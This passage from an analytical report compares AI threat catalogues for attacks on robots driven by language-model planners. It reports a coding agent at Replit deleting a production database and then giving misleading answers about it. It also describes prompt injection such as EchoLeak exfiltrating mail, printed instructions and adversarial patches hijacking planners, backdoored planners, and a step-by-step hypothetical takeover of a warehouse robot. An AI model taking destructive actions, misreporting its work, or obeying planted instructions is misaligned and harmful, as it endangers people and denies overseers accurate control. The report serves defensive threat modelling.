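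The rule is harder to follow for movement than for text. A web developer can make a model's output safe for a browser by encoding certain characters, and the same encoding works for every reader. But whether a robot can safely carry out the command "extend arm 40 centimetres" depends on whether someone is standing in the way.

The **supply chain** and **data and model poisoning** entries together describe the backdoored planner quite well. Respan notes that developers now download and share adapters, which specialise a larger model much as the soft prompt in Al Nahian and colleagues' study does. OWASP recommends digital signatures and file hashes because a model's documentation describes its origin without proving it. These checks would reveal a file swapped on its way to the robot maker, but not a backdoor that the supplier planted before signing the file, as in that study. OWASP does warn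 in the poisoning entry that routine tests can miss a backdoor.

### The ten risks for agents

The third column gives the incident, if any, that *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names for each risk.

| Number | Risk and meaning | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack: planted content changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
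| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse: the agent acts with access it shouldn't have | |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a tool or other component loaded at run time is malicious | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution: the agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
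| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning: false information in memory or current context misleads the agent | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: an attacker fakes or alters messages between agents | |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures: one error spreads through connected agents | |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: a person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | |
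| ASI10 | Rogue Agents: an agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues call these risks the lived experience of the first organisations to adopt agents. That slightly overstates the evidence, since the AutoGPT case was a demonstration by the security firm Positive Security. The Replit case, however, did real damage. According to *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a coding agent deleted the company's production database and then gave misleading answers about it.

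Goal hijacking is the agent version of indirect prompt injection. In a variant of EchoLeak that Sotiropoulos describes, a user asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an email thread, and a hidden instruction in the thread makes Copilot send earlier messages and attachments to an outsider without the user clicking on anything. The separate heading is useful because it draws attention to the change in the agent's goal rather than to the prompt injection that caused it.

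Tool misuse is more subtle because the agent has permission to use the tool and breaks no rule, yet causes harm. In Sotiropoulos's example, a tool accepts the request "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker gets the agent to treat valid records as old, and the agent deletes them.

The people behind the list have considered robots. In the same talk, between the slides on tool misuse and identity, Sotiropoulos includes one about a humanoid robot that starts at $5,900. The robot relies on a multimodal language model, and other software, including another agent, can control it remotely. The slide links to the code pages of Unitree, the maker of the robots affected by UniPwn. It focuses on price and availability and doesn't describe an attack or a defence.

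### What a ranked list can show

A ranked list helps a security team decide what to work on first. A small company with two security engineers can't work through ATLAS's 178 techniques and sub-techniques, but it can check ten weaknesses. The ranking also helps those engineers justify spending money on the first few.

A threat left out of an OWASP top ten may still be real and important. Fidelis Security, a security vendor, describes the agentic list as the quick version of a longer OWASP taxonomy with 17 threat types.

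Prompt injection's first place on the 2026 LLM list depends on the ranking method, which combines a community vote with incident data. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on raw incident numbers alone. OWASP attributes this to companies defending against prompt injection so heavily that few clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare. Under either explanation, a lower rank would not make the attack any less possible.

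Attacks on robots would rank low under both methods. There are very few confirmed incidents, and most people who build applications on language models don't work with robots, so they have little reason to vote for robot-specific risks. To enter the top ten, such a risk would have to displace one that affects thousands of chatbots.

OWASP also prefers widening existing entries to adding new ones. Respan reports that the 2026 edition put attacks through images under prompt injection because new categories with little content would have fragmented the list. A threat can therefore be on the list without having its own heading, so the absence of the word "robot" from the headings is weak evidence that the list omits attacks on robots.

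The order fits some systems better than others. Sensitive information disclosure is second and improper output handling is tenth, which suits a company whose chatbot can access customer records. The maker of a warehouse cart would probably reverse them. In his talk, Sotiropoulos similarly recommends different agentic entries for different kinds of deployment.

Another danger is that customers may treat the list as a certificate. OWASP's documents have no legal force, but Respan says auditors and large buyers use them as a baseline. A robot supplier could truthfully report that it had tested its planner against all ten LLM risks without measuring how hard the robot's gripper closes.

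### The gripper as a tool

In the agentic list's terms, a robot's gripper is a tool that the planner calls, just as an email assistant calls a function to send a message. Samarakoon and colleagues' attack, in which a printed instruction sends fruit to the wrong basket, can therefore be mapped to both lists. The last two rows assume that a robot carries out the plan, which the study didn't test.

| What happens | LLM list | Agentic list |
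|---|---|---|
| The camera photographs the note | Prompt Injection, with an image as the carrier | Agent Goal Hijack |
| The planner adopts the note's instruction | Prompt Injection | Agent Goal Hijack |
| The controller accepts a call with the wrong basket | Improper Output Handling | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| The arm puts the fruit in the wrong basket | Excessive Agency, as a damaging action | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |

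Both lists cover the attack from start to finish, and the agentic list needs only two entries to do so. Developers can also use the lists to look for defences, though OWASP's usual remedies for excessive agency work less well for an agent that controls a robot's gripper than for one that controls a mailbox.

Removing unnecessary functions wouldn't stop this attack, because the robot uses the same function to put fruit in the wrong basket as in the right one. Reducing permissions wouldn't help either if the robot needs every basket for its normal work. The email assistant could have managed with read-only access, but a gripper has to move things to do its job. Asking a person to approve every pick would work, but someone would have to supervise the robot whenever it sorts fruit.

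Under excessive agency, Respan lists a better defence, in which a separate program with fixed rules checks each privileged call against the original intent. If the operator asked for the blue basket and the planner's call names the red one, the program rejects the call. The note can't influence the program because the program never reads the photograph. This check works only if the call names a basket. If the planner sends coordinates instead, the program has to get the baskets' locations from a source other than the planner.

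### Timing, force, people and sensors

A software tool call is usually a single event that a program can allow or refuse, but a gripper's movement takes time, and a person can put a hand in the gripper's way after a check has approved the movement. OWASP suggests limiting how often an agent can act, which gives the owner more time to notice a problem before it causes much damage. This helps when an agent might send a thousand unwanted emails, but much less when a robot's first unwanted grip could injure someone's hand.

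Permissions in OWASP's examples cover which operations an agent may perform, such as reading or deleting a record, but not how much force it may use. "Close gripper" could be harmless at low force and break a finger at high force, even though the agent is calling the same tool on the same object. A developer could set a force limit in the controller, and OWASP's advice to enforce authorisation outside the model supports doing so. But neither list has a heading that would prompt a developer to consider force.

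The people mentioned in the two lists are mostly users, operators and attackers. Human-agent trust exploitation, the only heading that mentions humans, concerns someone who approves an agent's action, such as the finance worker in Sotiropoulos's example who approves a fraudulent payment. It doesn't cover bystanders who haven't approved anything, such as a visitor walking past a robot arm.

The lists also treat untrusted input as separate items, such as emails, web pages or image files. A developer can block a sender or check a document before the model reads it. One of Sotiropoulos's rules is to keep unvalidated outside data out of an agent's memory. A robot's camera, however, takes in outside data continuously, from anyone in the room, and the robot can't work without it.

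These omissions affect how OWASP's experts rate whole systems. Sotiropoulos ranks agents by risk, from an assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot at the low end to a network of agents from different organisations at the top. The ranking depends on how connected the agents are and how much access they have, so a single agent that controls a robotic arm would get the same rating as one that schedules meetings.

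### The 18 grades

These grades treat the two lists as one catalogue. They are based on the entries' definitions and the incidents OWASP uses to introduce them, so a physical example in either document's attack scenarios could raise a grade.

| Attack | Way in | Manipulation of the model | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken planner | General: Prompt Injection (LLM01) | General: Prompt Injection | General: Excessive Agency (LLM03) |
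| Backdoored planner | General: Supply Chain (LLM04) | General: Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) | General: Excessive Agency |
| Printed instruction | General: Prompt Injection | General: Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | General: Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) |
| Adversarial patch | General: Prompt Injection | General: Prompt Injection | General: Excessive Agency |
| Sensor interference | Absent | General: Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) | General: Excessive Agency |
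| Software takeover | General: Supply Chain | Absent | Absent |

The OWASP lists have no named cells, 15 general cells and three absent cells. ATLAS has two named, 15 general and one absent.

The adversarial patch gets "general" grades because OWASP's definition of prompt injection includes images and input that people can't read. A stricter grader might reasonably object that a patch contains no instruction, because the added attacks through images involve hidden instructions. Accepting that objection would change two more cells to "absent".

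The memory and context poisoning entry only partly covers sensor interference. It covers false information that an agent accepts as true, so it applies to a planner that accepts a false gyroscope reading. Neither list covers aiming sound, light or radio waves at a sensor.

The supply chain entry covers the initial break-in of a software takeover only from the buyer's side. A company that installs its own planner on a Unitree robot also gets Unitree's Bluetooth software, including any flaw in it. An intruder who exploits such a flaw can bypass the planner and send commands directly to the motor controller. The entry on insecure inter-agent communication comes closest to covering this step, because it includes fake messages that an agent accepts as genuine, but a motor controller isn't an agent. The excessive agency entry doesn't cover the resulting physical damage, because that damage doesn't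 come from a model's output.

### The proposed Physical AI initiative

At least one group has tried to fill this gap within OWASP. In May 2026, its website, PhysicalAI.boo, described the project as "seeking to join" the GenAI Security Project as a Physical AI initiative. The site said that OWASP had no top-ten list written for robots and that 2026 was the year to start fixing that.

The proposal has three parts. The first is threat modelling, which would adapt existing methods to robot arms, vehicles and industrial control systems. The second is incident response, including how to preserve evidence on a robot's onboard electronics. The third is governance, such as checklists for companies that buy robots. The group points out here that safety interlocks are not security controls. An interlock that stops an arm when a gate opens protects against accidents, but an intruder may be able to switch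 it off.

There is no public sign that OWASP has accepted the initiative. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced the new LLM list, a standard for controlling agents while they run and several other resources. The press release didn't mention Physical AI, but it needn't list every initiative. OWASP has, however, published an appendix on physical AI in its *GenAI Incident Response Guide*, which PhysicalAI.boo calls the first OWASP guidance specifically about AI that interacts with the physical world. The appendix covers how to contain a robot after an incident and how security staff should work with safety teams.

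The initiative's website has no threat list either, only four examples: prompt injection through a robot's vision system, false sensor signals, tampering with the software inside motor controllers, and malicious commands on the internal wiring that override the robot's safe limits. If OWASP made these into full entries, the printed instruction and sensor interference would probably get "named" grades for the way in. The last example would also fill the empty middle cell for software takeover, because it describes an intruder commanding the robot without going through the model.

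## Risk frameworks that include harm without an attacker

A warehouse cart might hit someone because an attacker stuck an adversarial pattern on a sign, because grease on its camera lens blurred the sign, or because its vision model reads signs poorly. The injury is the same in each case, but a catalogue of attacks such as ATLAS covers only the first cause.

The grease example is plausible, given how much blurred images affected the models in RoboCurve's test. The cause of a collision may also stay unclear for some time, since an attacker can peel off a sticker before anyone photographs the sign.

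Risk frameworks start from the possible harm, so they can cover all three causes, but it is difficult to keep attacks separate from accidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository does this fairly well, while Cisco's framework sometimes lists accidents under an attacker's goals.

### NIST's process for managing risk

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary process rather than a catalogue. To apply its four functions, the cart's owner might decide who is allowed to stop the fleet (govern), write down where the carts drive and who walks there (map), test how often they misread signs through clean and dirty lenses (measure), and then lower the speed limit or fit a bumper (manage). These steps are worth taking whether or not anyone attacks the carts.

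NIST's framework lists no attacks, so the 18-cell test doesn't apply to it. Safety is one of its themes, alongside validity, security, privacy and fairness, according to Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They add that NIST's framework lacks the detailed list of threats that security staff need for everyday work, and Huwyler makes the same complaint. Both offer lists of their own, so they have an interest in pointing out the gap, but they are right that an owner who follows NIST's process has to get the threats from somewhere else.

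### The MIT AI Risk Repository

For *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), researchers at MIT and several other institutions searched for published classifications of AI risk and copied out each risk with a quotation and page number. They then sorted the risks by cause and by subject.

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. In August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed Version 4, from 4 December 2025, as the latest update. The Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) says that Version 4 added nine frameworks and about 200 risks, but the total is only 113 higher than the 1,612 in the paper's April 2025 edition. Either the estimate was loose or the team removed some older entries.

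The researchers' Causal Taxonomy sorts risks by cause, using three questions about each one. The percentages come from the April 2025 edition.

| Question | Answers and share of risks |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | Human 39%, AI 41%, other 20% |
| With what intent? | Intentional 34%, unintentional 35%, other 31% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

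"Intentional" means the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. This is broader than an attack because it also covers an AI system that pursues its own goal. "Other" covers risks for which the source was ambiguous about intent or didn't specify it. The coders recorded the wording of each source without interpreting it, which helps explain why nearly a third of the risks have no clear intent.

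The figures of 34% and 35% measure how often people have written about deliberate and accidental harm, and a risk that ten frameworks mention can be counted ten times. The figures therefore don't show that the two kinds of harm are equally common.

Applied to the cart, the scheme separates the three collisions.

| Cause of the collision | Who or what | Intent | Closest subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
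| Pattern on the sign | Human | Intentional | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks (2.2) |
| Grease on the lens | Other | Unintentional | Lack of capability or robustness (7.3) |
| Poor vision model | AI | Unintentional | Lack of capability or robustness (7.3) |

All three occur after deployment. The last column comes from the Domain Taxonomy, which divides risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

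Physical injury has no domain or subdomain of its own. It can appear under at least five headings, depending on what caused it.

| Subdomain | What it covers that could injure someone |
|---|---|
| "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" | Manipulation that makes a system behave unsafely |
| "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" | Lethal autonomous weapons, and drones used as weapons |
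| "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" | AI that helps develop weapons or takes control of military hardware |
| "Lack of capability or robustness" | Unreliable behaviour in critical applications |
| "False or misleading information" | Physical harm to someone who acts on a wrong answer |

None of the 24 titles or short definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* mentions a robot or a vehicle. Weapons do appear, but their subdomain is numbered 4.3 on that page and 4.2 in the paper, so a citation should include the subdomain's name as well as its number.

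Autonomous weapons also show how hard it is to sort risks by subject and intent at once. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that these weapons can cause harm by accident as well as through malicious use, but they attribute most of the risks to deliberate human decisions. A drone that hits the wrong building because of a software fault could therefore be filed under malicious actors.

### Robots in the MIT database

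The individual records are more specific than the headings. Version 4 added the taxonomy from *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), which divides physical risks into "Purposeful or malicious harm" and "Accidental harm". Robey also led the RoboPAIR experiments.

In the category of purposeful harm, Perlo and colleagues describe robot dogs and driving assistants that attackers could jailbreak into detonating explosives or running into people. They add that an attacker could arrange a scene or write an instruction that makes a vision-language-action (VLA) model act dangerously, and that defences designed for only images or only text might miss such an attack.

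Accidental harm has many causes, including badly specified goals and broken hardware. A humanoid might put a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict that the glass will slide. A robot trained only in simulation may also meet conditions the simulator never included.

The repository's headings fit these records badly. PromptRiskDB, a separate website that republishes the data, files *Purposeful or malicious harm* under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. It puts *Physical Harm and Injury Risks*, a record about general-purpose models in embodied systems, under the same heading. A jailbroken robot dog that knocks over one pedestrian does not obviously belong there.

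The grades below are based on the subdomain descriptions and on Perlo and colleagues' passages on physical risk. Other records among the 1,725 could raise some of these grades.

| Attack | Way in | Manipulation of the model | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken planner | Named: Purposeful or malicious harm | Named: Purposeful or malicious harm | Named: Purposeful or malicious harm |
| Backdoored planner | General: security vulnerabilities and attacks (2.2) | General: 2.2, which includes poisoning | Named: Purposeful or malicious harm |
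| Printed instruction | Named: Purposeful or malicious harm | General: 2.2 | Named: Purposeful or malicious harm |
| Adversarial patch | Named: Purposeful or malicious harm | Named: Purposeful or malicious harm | Named: Purposeful or malicious harm |
| Sensor interference | General: 2.2 | General: lack of robustness (7.3) | Named: Purposeful or malicious harm |
| Software takeover | General: 2.2 | General: 2.2 | Named: Purposeful or malicious harm |

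The MIT repository therefore has 11 named cells, seven general and none absent. ATLAS has only two named cells.

All the named cells depend on a single record, added to the database in December 2025. Judged only by the subdomains' titles and short definitions, all 18 cells would be general, because subdomain 2.2 covers almost any weakness in AI software or hardware that leads to unsafe behaviour.

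Several of the grades are generous. The printed instruction and the patch count as named ways in because an attacker arranges both scenes, although the record mentions neither notes nor patterns. Food in the wrong basket counts as physical harm, though the harm is slight. But a summary figure in Perlo and colleagues' paper lists "sensor spoofing" as a cause of physical harm, and counting it would raise the way-in grade for sensor interference.

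The high score is little indication of how useful the repository is to a tester. The record is a paragraph from a policy paper, so a tester can learn from it that someone might jailbreak a robot dog, but not how to try it. PromptRiskDB has a field for attack techniques connected to each risk, and it lists none for this record. The repository is more useful to a risk manager who wants to check whether a company's list of possible harms omits a whole category.

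### Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework

Cisco, a networking and security company, published its framework in December 2025. Chang and colleagues designed its four-level scheme to cover both attacks on AI systems and harmful content that the systems produce.

| Level | Number | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19 | What the attacker wants | Goal Hijacking (OB-001) |
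| Technique | 40 | How the attacker gets it | Multi-Modal Injection and Manipulation (AITech-1.4) |
| Subtechnique | 112 | A particular variant | Image-Text Injection (AISubtech-1.4.1) |
| Procedure | Not counted | The exact steps and tools | The wording and position of a printed note |

The example of a procedure is invented, because Chang and colleagues don't catalogue procedures, which they consider too numerous and too quick to change.

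The report's appendix labels only 111 entries as subtechniques. The missing one is probably Model Inversion, which is labelled as a technique but has the three-part number of a subtechnique. Other identifiers are less reliable. For example, AITech-1.3 is Multi-Agent Prompt Injection in the body of the report but Goal Manipulation in the appendix. Two companies using only the number could think they had tested for the same attack when they hadn't.

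Twenty-five of the 112 subtechniques are types of harmful content, such as hate speech, malware and unauthorised medical advice, and all of them belong to one technique, Harmful Content (AITech-15.1). Cisco also has separate lists of 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools, and 22 threats to the supply chain. Both lists map back to the main scheme.

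Only one objective, "Cyber-Physical / Sensor Attacks" (OB-017), covers physical systems. Its only technique, "Sensor Spoofing", has one subtechnique, "Sensor Spoofing: Action Signals (audio, visual)". By comparison, Protocol Manipulation, which concerns messages between software components, has six subtechniques.

The content list includes weapons and violence under "Weapons / CBRN Risks" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and "Violence and Public Safety Threat". These entries cover a model that explains how to build a weapon, but not a robot arm that stabs someone, because the arm doesn't produce any content.

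No entry has a robot or a vehicle in its title, although Chang and colleagues write that the framework can extend to humanoids and apply to autonomous vehicles. In a conference talk, Cisco (2026) listed AI in physical devices under "Future Threats". That label is hard to defend because Robey and colleagues had already jailbroken a commercially available robot dog in 2024.

The Cisco grades use the titles in the appendix and the definitions in the body of the report.

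| Attack | Way in | Manipulation of the model | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken planner | General: Direct Prompt Injection (AITech-1.1) | General: Jailbreak (AITech-2.1) | General: Cyber-Physical / Sensor Attacks (OB-017) |
| Backdoored planner | General: Supply Chain Compromise (OB-009) | General: Backdoors and Trojans (AISubtech-9.2.2) | General: OB-017 |
| Printed instruction | General: Indirect Prompt Injection (AITech-1.2) | General: Image-Text Injection (AISubtech-1.4.1) | General: OB-017 |
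| Adversarial patch | General: Image Manipulation (AISubtech-1.4.2) | General: Image Manipulation | General: OB-017 |
| Sensor interference | Named: Sensor Spoofing (AITech-17.1) | Named: Sensor Spoofing | General: OB-017 |
| Software takeover | General: Unauthorized Access (AITech-14.1) | General: Communication Compromise (OB-004) | General: OB-017 |

Cisco's framework has two cells marked "named", 16 marked "general" and none marked "absent". The marks for the six cells in the last column rely on the word "cyber-physical" in the title of an objective whose only technique concerns sensors. A strict grader could mark all six "absent", just as one could reject ATLAS's External Harms.

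Communication Compromise covers an intruder who overrides the model's commands, a case that ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists all omit. Its definition includes tampering with tool calls and injecting messages between components. An intruder who changes "stop" to "go" between the planner and the motors roughly fits that definition.

### Cisco's comparison with its rivals

Chang and colleagues use seven dimensions to compare their framework with ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy of attacks, the OWASP lists, and guidelines from AI companies. They give their own framework a "Yes" on all seven dimensions and the other four a total of three "Yes" marks.

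Cisco has a commercial interest in this result. It presents its *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* on the website of AI Defense, a product it sells, and Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025) reports that the company was mapping the product to the framework. Amy Chang, the framework's lead author, told Axios that her team had found existing frameworks insufficient.

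The team also chose the dimensions, and one of them, "unified integration", nearly describes what Cisco set out to build, so a catalogue with a narrower purpose could hardly score well on it. At least one mark is now out of date. ATLAS gets a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, but its July 2026 release has 27 entries that apply only to agents.

None of the seven dimensions covers physical effects. On the 18 cells, Cisco's framework does better than ATLAS by one cell, which is too small a difference to mean anything. A chatbot company might reasonably prefer Cisco's framework for its list of harmful content, but a robot maker would gain very little by switching to it.

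### Whether accidents belong in a threat catalogue

In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy*, Huwyler argues that ATLAS concentrates on malicious intent and largely leaves out other failures, such as unfair outputs, unintended behaviour and drift (the loss of accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from a model's training data). Huwyler writes that these failures often carry higher operational risk than attacks.

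The description of ATLAS is accurate, but Huwyler's incident data only weakly support the claim about risk. In the preprint's methods section, unreliable outputs and biases are the most common failures among the 133 cases. In its results section, however, misuse, which is mostly deliberate, is much more common than unreliable outputs, and the counts for biases and drift are low. Huwyler suggests that companies rarely disclose biases and drift, which is likely, but it means that public records can't show how common they are.

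A better argument for including accidents is that people in the aisle need protection from both accidents and attacks. A bumper that cuts the robot's power protects them equally well whether the robot fails because of an adversarial sticker, grease or a poor model.

The argument against including accidents is that they make a catalogue's model of the attacker less clear. Testers plan mock attacks around an attacker's goals, and accidents don't involve any. If half the entries in ATLAS had no attacker, defenders couldn't use it to work out what an intruder would do next, which is its main purpose.

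Attacks and accidents also need different arithmetic. Suppose a cart's camera and laser scanner each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, for unrelated reasons. Both then miss the same person about once in a million encounters:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That calculation is useless against an attacker who knows about both sensors and interferes with them together. It can also fail for accidents, since fog may affect both sensors at once, but only an attacker would search for the combination that causes a crash.

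This objection applies to Huwyler's method. A company using it estimates how often each threat will occur and how much it will cost, then simulates the possible losses. The company can use maintenance records to estimate how often lenses get dirty. But there are almost no confirmed attacks on robots to count, and their frequency could jump as soon as someone publishes an easy way to carry them out.

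Some of the mixing of attacks with other harms is simply poor classification. Huwyler's "misuse" domain includes both jailbreaks and "shadow AI", which usually means staff using AI tools without their employer's approval. Cisco describes its objectives as attackers' goals, but one of them, "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content" (OB-015), includes hallucinations. Chang and colleagues write that harmful content needn't result from an attack, yet their scheme classifies hallucinations as a subtechnique even when there is no attacker.

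MIT's separate field for intent is the better solution. It lets a reader exclude accidents when planning a mock attack and include them when deciding where to fit bumpers. A catalogue for robots could also keep separate entries for causes but shared entries for physical results, so that a crushed hand has the same entry whether an attacker's stickers or accidental grease led to it. An investigator could then record the injury on the first day and add the cause later if it is found.

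## Catalogues and standards for embedded devices, industrial machines and robots

A warehouse cart with a vision model and planner also relies on embedded systems, which are small computers built into the cart that read sensors, drive motors and exchange messages over internal wiring. MITRE publishes three catalogues of attacks on such machinery: the Embedded Systems Threat Matrix (ESTM), its companion EMB3D, and the part of ATT&CK for industrial control systems.

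Together, the device catalogues can describe a software takeover from the first radio signal to the broken shelf, which ATLAS and the other catalogues that start from the model can't do. But the device catalogues have almost nothing on how someone could trick the cart's planner into giving a bad order.

### The Embedded Systems Threat Matrix

ESTM grew out of work on aircraft. According to MITRE's *The Embedded Systems Threat Matrix* (2025), a 2020 effort to assess complex systems with embedded parts found a large gap in existing frameworks, especially for avionics. MITRE released the current version, ESTM 3.0, in September 2025 and formally announced it in January 2026. The announcement (MITRE, 2026) lists robotics among the sectors that can use it, along with transport, energy, healthcare and industrial controls. The US Air Force office that protects weapon systems from cyberattack collaborated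 on ESTM.

Zuniga, Janson and colleagues (2025) built the first version of their *Embedded Systems Threat Matrix* by merging ATT&CK's lists for office networks, mobile phones and industrial control. They then checked every technique and kept those they judged relevant to embedded systems. They seem to have judged relevance loosely, because the list still includes entries on Windows help files and on stealing data from apps such as Facebook and WeChat, which a typical embedded device is unlikely to use.

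The matrix has 13 tactics and, by MITRE's count, 218 techniques. The published list stops at EST000215 because MITRE merged three entries on electrical, gas and fluid systems into a broader one. The following entries from MITRE's *Techniques* are the most relevant to a robot.

| Entry | What the attacker does | MITRE's example |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized Command Message (EST000215) | Sends a legitimate command for a harmful purpose | Powering down an aircraft's engines in flight |
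| Modify Parameter (EST000209) | Changes a value that sets how long or how far something moves | Running a motor for the wrong number of seconds |
| Data Manipulation (EST000193) | Changes sensor data, settings or control values | Altering electrical signals to cause physical damage |
| Non-Self Originated Sensor Signal (EST000030) | Uses an outside signal to trigger malware or disturb a chip | Firing a laser at the vehicle |
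| Alarm Suppression (EST000190) | Stops a warning from reaching the operator | Fixing a value in memory so that the alarm never sounds |

ATLAS has nothing as direct as the first two, which would immediately make a tester think of making the cart drive too fast or too far.

Zuniga and colleagues deliberately included proofs of concept and theoretical techniques as well as known weaknesses, so no technique is left out just because few attacks on robots have been confirmed. However, readers can't tell from MITRE's list which techniques have ever worked, because it gives only an identifier, a name and a description for each, with no equivalent of ATLAS's maturity rating. ESTM also offers no defences.

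No technique in the list is about a learned model, although some titles could suggest otherwise. Input Injection (EST000097) is unrelated to prompt injection. In MITRE's example, malware detects that a pilot has switched on a piece of equipment and immediately sends the "off" command.

The two entries closest to a model backdoor describe malware that activates only under certain conditions. One kind runs only inside a chosen area, such as a country's borders. The other checks the state of the machine, for instance whether an aircraft's sensors report weight on its wheels. An attacker can use a backdoor in a planner for the same effect. Malware contains an instruction that tests for the condition, and an analyst who finds that instruction can read it, whereas a backdoored planner stores its trigger in weights that look like any other model's.

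Even the worked example in Zuniga and colleagues' paper does not include physical harm. At a student-style hacking contest in 2021 that MITRE built around drones, participants used a shortened matrix to describe their attacks. In the accompanying scenario, the attacker enters through the drone's radio, exploits badly managed memory, crosses an internal connection to the main processor, and then steals data, presumably without stopping the drone's flight.

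### EMB3D

EMB3D starts from the device's design, so it suits a manufacturer better than a tester. In MITRE's procedure, the manufacturer first records the device's properties, such as its network services and how it loads software. It then uses a mapping to find the threats associated with each property, and checks whether the device is exposed to each one. Every threat comes with suggested defences, which ESTM does not provide.

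Zuniga and colleagues give an example of how entries in EMB3D and ESTM correspond. EMB3D has an entry on devices that leak secrets through memory timing, and ESTM has a matching technique in which an intruder uses such a leak to gain higher permissions. In August 2025, MITRE was still working on a full mapping between the two.

MITRE's *EMB3D Threats Enumeration* contains 81 threats: 16 in hardware, 26 in system software, 30 in applications and nine in networking. None of the titles mentions a learned model, training data or a false sensor reading, although MITRE (2024) thanks robotics companies for their feedback. MITRE also accepts proofs of concept and theoretical research, not only real attacks, as evidence for a threat, and plenty of research on fooling vision models had been published by then.

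The entries on false messages are the most useful for robots. MITRE's *TID-406* covers devices that accept connections or data without checking who sent them. It cites a case in Poland where a teenager programmed a remote control to switch railway junctions. MITRE's *TID-407* covers devices that obey a recording of an earlier message, and cites an incident in Dallas where somebody falsely set off the city's tornado sirens. Both attackers needed to know how to send a message the machinery would accept, but not much else about how it worked.

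### ATT&CK for industrial control systems

The industrial part of MITRE's ATT&CK covers the equipment that runs factories, power stations and water plants. In version 20, from October 2026, this part has 12 tactics, 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques.

Two of the tactics, Impair Process Control and Inhibit Response Function, correspond closely to what ATLAS lacks. *The MITRE matrix*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), defines the first as manipulating, disabling or damaging the processes that run the plant. In the second, the attacker keeps safety functions and physical protections from working, or prevents operators from responding to a problem. For a cart, the first would include driving it into the wrong aisle, and the second would include disabling its emergency stop.

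The catalogue also describes physical consequences. MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020) covers a runaway condition in which operators can't issue commands, even after the attacker has stopped interfering. Its example is an attack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014, in which control components failed and a blast furnace underwent an uncontrolled shutdown. MITRE's *Damage to Property* covers harm to equipment and its surroundings. Loss of Safety covers attacks on systems whose only purpose is to make a process fail safely. The copy of the ATT&CK data on Hugging Face pairs Loss of Safety with mechanical protection, such as interlocks and release valves.

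Damage to Property and two similar entries describe outcomes, so they don't tell a defender much about what to look for. According to *Inhibit Response Function (TA0107)*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, these techniques may not be detectable themselves, but a defender may be able to detect or limit the behaviour that leads to them.

Version 20 puts its AI-focused techniques in the Enterprise part, so the industrial part comes no closer to covering learned models. The industrial additions concern running code and controlling compromised equipment. This division made sense when AI was used in offices and machines ran on conventional software, but assessing a robot with a language-model planner requires both parts.

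### A software takeover from start to finish

Suppose an intruder uses a wireless flaw like the one in Unitree's robots to take over a warehouse robot and crash it. The steps after the break-in are invented, but each closely matches an entry in one of the three catalogues.

| What the intruder does | Closest entry |
|---|---|
| Probes for robots within wireless range | ESTM: Active Scanning (EST000189) |
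| Breaks in through the wireless connection | ESTM: Exploit via Radio Interfaces (EST000007) |
| Runs commands on the onboard computer | ESTM: Command-Line Interface (EST000016) |
| Changes the firmware so that a restart doesn't help | ESTM: Persistent Firmware (EST000036) |
| Spreads to another robot by radio | ESTM: System Interface Traversal via RF (EST000141) |
| Poses as the planner on the internal wiring | ESTM: Subsystem Masquerading (EST000083) |
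| Orders the wheels to turn | ESTM: Unauthorized Command Message (EST000215) |
| Raises the speed limit | ESTM: Modify Parameter (EST000209) |
| Keeps the operator's stop order from arriving | ESTM: Block Command Message (EST000191) |
| Leaves the operator unable to regain control | ATT&CK: Loss of Control (T0827) |
| Drives the robot into a shelf | ATT&CK: Damage to Property (T0879) |

ESTM fits the break-in unusually well. Unlike ATLAS, it has an entry on radio interfaces, which includes the 2.4 GHz band that Bluetooth uses. It also covers movement from one vehicle to another, which is how the Unitree researchers feared an infection might spread.

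A manufacturer could use EMB3D to work backwards from the attacks in the same table to the device weaknesses that make them easier. For example, the firmware change is easier if the device allows unauthenticated firmware installation (TID-211), and the false movement order is easier if the motors accept unauthorised messages (TID-406).

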